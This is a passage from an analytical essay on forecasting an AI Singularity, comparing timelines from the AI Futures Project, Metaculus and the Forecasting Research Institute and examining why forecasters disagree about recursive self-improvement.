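The economist Robert Solow, quoted by Roodman, joked about this difference, saying that it is one thing to claim that a quantity will eventually exceed any bound and quite another to claim that it will do so "before Christmas". The second claim can be checked once the date has passed.

No amount of waiting can disprove the prediction that a Singularity will eventually happen or prove the prediction that it never will, because it could still happen later. A Singularity would settle the question. Human extinction before one occurred would also settle it, by ruling a Singularity out, but nobody would be alive to observe the result.

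One way to make "eventually" testable is to state a hazard, the chance that the event happens in a given year if it hasn't happened already. At a constant hazard of 20% a year, the chance that the event still hasn't happened falls below 5% after about 14 years. The wait is roughly 3 divided by the hazard, so it is about a century at 3% and about 3,000 years at 0.1%. Only people who expect the Singularity soon can be shown wrong in their lifetimes, so forecasters who avoid giving dates put their reputations at less risk, but this doesn't necessarily make their arguments better.

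Another way is to give a probability and a deadline, such as 60% by 2040. A single miss wouldn't refute such a forecast, as Good's case shows, but we could compare it with rival forecasts.

Most forecasts also need conditions, because a treaty that stopped AI research would not show that the technical reasoning had been wrong. The conditions have to be definite, since a phrase like Chalmers's "absent defeaters" could be used to excuse almost any failure. If a forecast assumes that nobody slows AI down, the forecaster should decide beforehand whether a delay like Anthropic's six-week one would cancel it, perhaps by saying that only a halt of a year or more at every leading company counts.

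The event needs an equally definite description. Altman has already said that we are in the singularity, so a forecast that people could settle by quoting AI executives might have come true in July 2026. A better forecast would be: "If no law limits the size of training runs before 2036, there is a 50% chance that by then an AI company will have released a model that AI developed without any human decisions." The probability and date are only examples, but people could check in 2036 whether the event had happened.

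Unlike someone who expects a sudden trigger, someone who expects a steady climb can also offer earlier tests. They might predict that AI will lead 80% of Anthropic's research by 2028, and that each gain in capability will add more to research effort than the last. If neither happened, they would have to reconsider long before 2035.

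## Why do forecasters disagree about whether self-improvement is inevitable?

In 2026 some forecasters expected AI to outdo the best human AI researchers within about a year, while the median expert on a large panel expected AGI around mid-century. The gap is partly because they were forecasting different events under different assumptions. The rest comes from disagreement about what will happen once AI does most AI research and about which past trends to trust.

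### 2027, 2032 or the late 2050s?

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a small group that published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. One of its members, Eli Lifland, explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the group had seen no good scenario that tried to follow events all the way through. In the group's latest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without any AI.

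In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi puts the chance of this happening in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under 50%". Clark gives a better than 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will exist that could plausibly build its own successor without human help. He says he came to this view reluctantly.

Clark also signed the most prominent recent paper on the subject, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). The other 21 signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Chan, Winter and colleagues give no probability, but they say that AI will complete months-long research projects by mid-2028 according to some tentative extrapolations, and that we should take the possibility of full automation within the next few years seriously.

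Forecasters on the website Metaculus fall in between. In early 2026 they gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, according to TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026). In late July, Metaculus's own list of AGI questions showed October 2032 for the "first general AI system", which must, among other things, pass a long Turing test and direct a robot to assemble a model car. The date for a "weakly general" system, which needs no robot, was August 2028.

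The latest dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of 339 experts, which *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes. In April and May 2026, the institute asked the panel and a group of superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, how likely it is that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if they do, in which year. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gives an 80% chance. If the panellists do agree, the median expert expects it to be in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also give an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

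It is tempting to shorten this to "experts expect AGI in 2050", but that ignores the 20% chance that most panellists never agree, or agree only after 2100. Multiplying by 80% gives a 40% chance by 2050 and reaches even odds only around 2057. (This is rough, because the 80% and the dates are medians of separate answers.)

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast | Assumes no slowdown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI researchers that a company would choose over the best humans | Likely in 2027 | Yes |
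| Clark, May 2026 | AI that could plausibly build its successor alone | Over 60% by the end of 2028 | Not stated |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | AI with general abilities, including control of a robot | Median of October 2032 | No |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | About 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065 | No |

### How much later is AGI than a superhuman AI researcher?

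The panel's demanding definition of AGI requires a system that is on sale and costs no more than five times as much as a person doing the same work. It must also outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. An AI that had taken over all of Anthropic's research but was only average at divorce law would not qualify, and neither would one that a company kept secret.

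So the AI Futures Project and the panel could both be right, but only if AI took about 30 years to master the remaining occupations after replacing the best AI researchers in 2027. Most people who expect AI to replace those researchers so early think the other occupations would follow much sooner, because they expect the automated researchers to produce better AI. If both forecasts are right, this feedback loop must be weak, or something must hold it back.

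Even AGI may not bring about a Singularity. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, panellists imagined that AI progresses rapidly up to 2030. In this scenario, as an earlier survey describes it, AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Even then, the median expert expects advanced economies to grow by only 5% a year in 2050, up from about 2% recently, and gives a one in ten chance of at least 10%. Chan and colleagues explain that even AI that is superhuman at everything might not speed up technology very much, because experiments take time, factories need supply chains for specialised materials, and companies have to comply with regulations.

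### A question that split researchers in half

Since 2016, Katja Grace's research group, AI Impacts, has asked people who publish at leading machine-learning conferences how likely it is that an argument for the feedback loop is broadly correct. According to the argument, if AI does nearly all research and development, its improvements will speed up further progress, and this could make technology advance more than ten times as fast within five years.

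In 2016, 12% of the researchers surveyed called a self-improvement loop quite likely (above 80%), 17% likely, 21% about even, 24% unlikely and 26% quite unlikely (20% or less). Taking the middle of each range gives an average of about 43%. In the 2022 and 2023 surveys, slightly more than half chose "about even" or higher, compared with 50% in 2016. ChatGPT's release between those two later surveys apparently did little to change researchers' minds.

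This question is useful because it assumes that AI already does nearly all the research, so whether someone finds the argument convincing need not depend on when they expect that to happen. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) summarises the computer scientist Toby Walsh's objections to the argument. One is that faster thinking would not by itself make AI smarter than people, just as a dog will never beat a decent human at chess, however fast it thinks.

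Everitt and colleagues reply with Bostrom's suggestion that an AI might think up to a million times faster than a person, and so do more than a millennium of mental work in a day. Thinking faster wouldn't help Walsh's dog, which would still lose at chess. But it would help an AI that can replace the best researchers, because people of that ability have been improving AI for 70 years. Walsh's point is strongest if Klainerman is right to doubt that AI can invent new concepts.

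### Three numbers multiplied

We can separate these disagreements by splitting the forecast into three probabilities and multiplying them, much as Nielsen did. Suppose a Singularity this century requires that people can build AI able to do nearly all AI research, that the resulting feedback loop is strong enough, and that nobody stops it. The numbers are invented.

| Forecaster | Feasible | Loop strong enough | Not stopped | Chance of a Singularity |
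|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believer | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 49% |
| Expects restraint | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 27% |
| Doubts the loop | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 16% |

None of these people would say that a Singularity is inevitable, and they all agree that AI can probably automate AI research. The believer and the person who expects restraint agree on the technical questions, so they would have to argue about treaties and whether companies keep their promises. That argument would hardly change the forecast of the person who doubts the loop, which would rise only from 16% to 18% even if it were certain that nobody would stop the process. The AI Impacts surveys show that 0.6 and 0.2 are both ordinary estimates of the loop's probability.

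The weakness of this method is that the factors affect one another. People are more likely to intervene if the loop is strong, because that is frightening. Suppose there is a 60% chance of a strong loop and a 50% chance that people would stop it, but nobody would stop a weak one. The overall chance that nobody intervenes is then 70%. A forecaster who used that figure would get 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7, or 38%. The right answer is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 27%, because the last factor has to be the chance that nobody stops a strong loop.

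*Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* applies the same method to a longer list of conditions and multiplies their probabilities to get 0.4%. When a reader objected that cheaper AI and a huge expansion of chip production would tend to happen together, the reply was that the forecast allows for this, because its 46% for chip production assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded and would otherwise be much lower. This is the right way to do the calculation, but it is hard, because forecasters have to imagine a world in which several things they find unlikely have already happened, and then judge the next step. Those who fail to imagine this fully will give every later step too low a probability.

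### Does the forecast include restraint?

The AI Futures Project's date for the superhuman researcher assumes no long slowdown, so we can't compare it directly with the panel's forecast, which allows for wars, treaties and anything else that might happen before 2100. If "likely" means 60% and there is a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to push the event beyond 2027, the unconditional chance is 42%. Zvi makes the same adjustment without numbers. He would be surprised not to see something close to a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028 if people do nothing to slow down, but he notes that collective action would lengthen his timelines.

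In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert on the panel gives a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, and a 75% chance by 2034. Panellists who expected a restriction soon thought that AI had already become dangerous enough to prompt one. Those who expected it later argued that companies were restraining themselves, so governments wouldn't have to intervene.

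But a ban on releasing a model would not prevent a company from using it for research, which is where self-improvement would happen. A forecaster could be certain of such a ban by 2030 and still assign a probability of 0.9 to "not stopped". The pauses of 2026 are more relevant, but they were short. To assign a much lower probability, a forecaster would have to expect a restriction that nobody has yet agreed to, such as a limit on how much AI research AI systems may do.

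### Which curve to extend

Most near-term forecasts extend a trend, and small choices about the trend move the date by years. METR measures the length of tasks that an AI can complete with a given reliability, based on how long they would take a skilled person. In April 2026, the task length at 80% reliability was about an hour and a half. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) used the trend in this measure to forecast an "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

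Kokotajlo had previously assumed that the figure doubled every 5.5 months and would have to reach three years of work. He shortened the doubling time to four months, mostly because of new data, and lowered the threshold to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. If a year has 2,000 working hours, growing from 1.5 hours to three years requires about 12 doublings, which would take until autumn 2031 at the old rate. Reaching one year requires about 10.4 doublings, which would take until autumn 2029 at the new rate. Kokotajlo's median was mid-2028, which is possible only if the doublings get faster.

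Forecasters disagree strongly about whether they will, and Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, call this a huge weakness of the method. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. They subtract one from the speedup, so that no help counts as zero, and assume that the result keeps doubling. If AI made programmers twice as fast today, the result would be one. If it doubled every six months, it would reach 16 in two years, and programmers would be 17 times as fast. If it doubled every year, this would take four years.

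The group's November forecast moved because of a new estimate from METR, which judged that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speedup from AI, which is five months ahead of their *AI 2027* scenario. The same conversion gives about 1.2 at the bottom of METR's range and 2.4 at the top. Even if we knew the exact speedup, we would not know whether the loop can sustain itself. The forecast of 2027 depends on the assumption that the speedup will keep rising steeply.

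Naam thinks these curves are badly misleading, as he explains in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Test tasks need a clear right answer so that a computer can score them, and real work is messier. He reports that between June and October, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than the METR trend or *AI 2027* would predict. He says the gap is widening.

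Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, because Anthropic has not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's. The AI Futures Project's November update relies on an estimate for Anthropic. So each side may be right about a different company. They also measure different things, since research could speed up a lot if AI got much better at short tasks but no better at long ones. We would learn more from Anthropic publishing the same task data as OpenAI than from another year of benchmark scores.

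The panel's record suggests that its experts err in the opposite direction, by forecasting progress that is too slow. Asked when AI would do eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability, the median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster said 2028. AI could do tasks of an hour and a half at that reliability in April 2026, so the experts' date implies that task length will double every year and a half to two years. The recent trend is a doubling about every four months. For the end of 2026, the median forecasts of experts, superforecasters and the general public were all between three and four hours. METR put Claude Mythos Preview at three hours and six minutes before the survey closed.

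The same thing had happened a few months earlier with a set of hard programming problems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best AI would solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. These misses are a good reason to move the panel's dates earlier, but we can't tell from them how much earlier, because all these tests are the tidy kind that Naam distrusts.

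### They keep changing their minds

The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reports that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had slipped from 2027 to 2028 before the scenario came out. The group kept 2027 because he still thought it was the most likely year. In December 2025 the group's *AI Futures Model* put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had, largely because it predicted less help from AI before that point. The group then shortened its timelines in April, again slightly in August, and by much more in November.

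Other forecasters followed a similar path. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* tracks individuals because an average can change just because different people answer. Only one of them moved their forecast earlier during 2025, but everyone who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

Forecasters who expect next month's news to convince them that AGI is closer should update their forecasts now. A long run of changes in the same direction therefore suggests that people are reacting too slowly. Zvi makes this complaint about November, asking why anyone needed METR to confirm what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months. But forecasts moved the other way in 2025, so someone who had followed the latest trend in opinion would have been wrong at the start of 2026.

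### Is the argument really about philosophy?

Fisher and Severini argue that such disputes are mostly philosophical disagreements about history and technological change. They call people who expect AI to transform society "transformationalists" and people who doubt it "skeptics", and they divide each camp by how certain its members claim to be. Kurzweil is a strong transformationalist and Bostrom a weak one. Weak skeptics such as Modis also make long-range forecasts but expect progress to level off. Strong skeptics, such as the philosopher Margaret Boden, think nobody can usefully make such forecasts.

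By this scheme, almost everyone in the table of forecasts is a weak transformationalist, since they give probabilities or attach conditions. So the division into two camps doesn't explain why one group says 2027 and another the 2050s. The scheme does show that the table leaves out strong skeptics, who don't give dates, and so makes opinion look more united than it is.

Fisher and Severini say that everyone in the debate has to answer three questions that science cannot settle: whether non-biological intelligence is possible, how far ahead we can sensibly predict, and whether technological growth will accelerate, stay steady or stagnate.

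The philosopher John Searle argued that running a program is not enough for understanding. No experiment will refute him, but a forecast of an intelligence explosion could be correct even if he is right. Self-improvement works just as well if a machine that understands nothing can still find a better way to train its successor, and we can observe whether it does.

How far ahead to predict is partly a matter of taste. The economist Daron Acemoglu deliberately limited his estimate of AI's economic effects to the next ten years, and he found them to be small. His estimate isn't evidence against a Singularity in 2060, because it doesn't look that far ahead. But we can check whether people who forecast two, five or ten years ahead do better than chance, which is partly why the panel exists.

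The question about growth is the most measurable of the three. Fisher and Severini describe a race between innovations and the bottlenecks that hold them up, in which technology stagnates if bottlenecks grow faster and reaches a Singularity if innovations do. For AI research, this nearly amounts to whether r is below or above 1. Fisher and Severini cite an estimate that research productivity across the economy halves about every 13 years. Chan and colleagues rely on some of the same research but use central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for AI. They calculate that if r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, it would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

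The two figures are compatible. Research productivity fell while the number of researchers grew slowly, but an automated workforce might grow 100-fold in months or years. Forecasters disagree about whether to extrapolate from two centuries of human researchers, whose good ideas don't directly increase their numbers, or from a few years of data on software that can be copied. This choice of reference class is partly philosophical, but evidence that AI progress kept speeding up on a fixed number of chips would largely settle it.

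Fisher and Severini's criticism of the surveys is stronger. They suspect that the polls Bostrom relied on in 2014 attracted people who already believed in AGI, since about 68% of the respondents came from conferences the pollsters had organised. Everitt and colleagues report median forecasts between 2040 and 2050 for the groups polled, and 2061 for a survey of presenters at two mainstream machine-learning conferences. In the machine-learning survey, Asian researchers expected AI to outperform workers at every task more than 30 years sooner than North American researchers did. People at the same conferences read the same papers, so differences in technical evidence can hardly explain the gap.

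Fisher and Severini's study dates from January 2025, before most measurements of automated AI research existed. Since then, several forecasters have moved their predicted dates by years in response to data, which they would not do if the disagreement were only philosophical. On the question of whether a Singularity will *ever* happen, however, Fisher and Severini are largely right, because measurements of Claude's productivity in 2026 are not evidence about whether people could enforce a ban for a thousand years.

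### Looking for the crux

Asking forecasters what they would believe after seeing a particular result can show why they disagree. In METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters predicted how much progress would accelerate under several hypothetical conditions. Two forecasters who agree on what a result would mean but not on how likely it is can wait for the result to settle their disagreement, but if they disagree about what it would mean, the result won't settle anything and may drive them further apart.

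The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 superforecasters and domain experts to look for the "crux" questions behind their disagreement about the danger from AI. Researchers call this an *adversarial collaboration*, because people who disagree design the tests together. In the institute's 2024 report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at around 20%, and a sceptical group put it at around 0.1%. Weeks of discussion barely changed these estimates, and no question that would be settled within a few years explained much of the gap.

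The two groups' forecasts were much closer when the question covered the next thousand years. The concerned group gave about a 40% chance of a very bad outcome from AI, and the sceptics about 30%. The gap was smaller partly because this question also counted outcomes less extreme than extinction. But the sceptics evidently did not think that powerful AI was impossible or bound to be harmless. They expected it to arrive slowly enough for people to deal with the dangers this century. The groups disagreed much more about whether it would happen soon than about whether it would happen eventually.

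A similar exchange took place between *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay in which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity. They expect AI's effects to take decades, because organisations are slow to adopt new methods even when the technology is ready. In November 2025, members of both sides published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that today's AI is a normal technology, that a "strong AGI" arriving in the next decade would not be, and that governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion.

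So they mostly disagree about whether such an AI is coming soon, and much less about what it would do. The panel's median expert seems to disagree with both sides, because the 5% growth that expert forecasts for two decades after AI matches the best humans at everything would be fast but still fairly normal.
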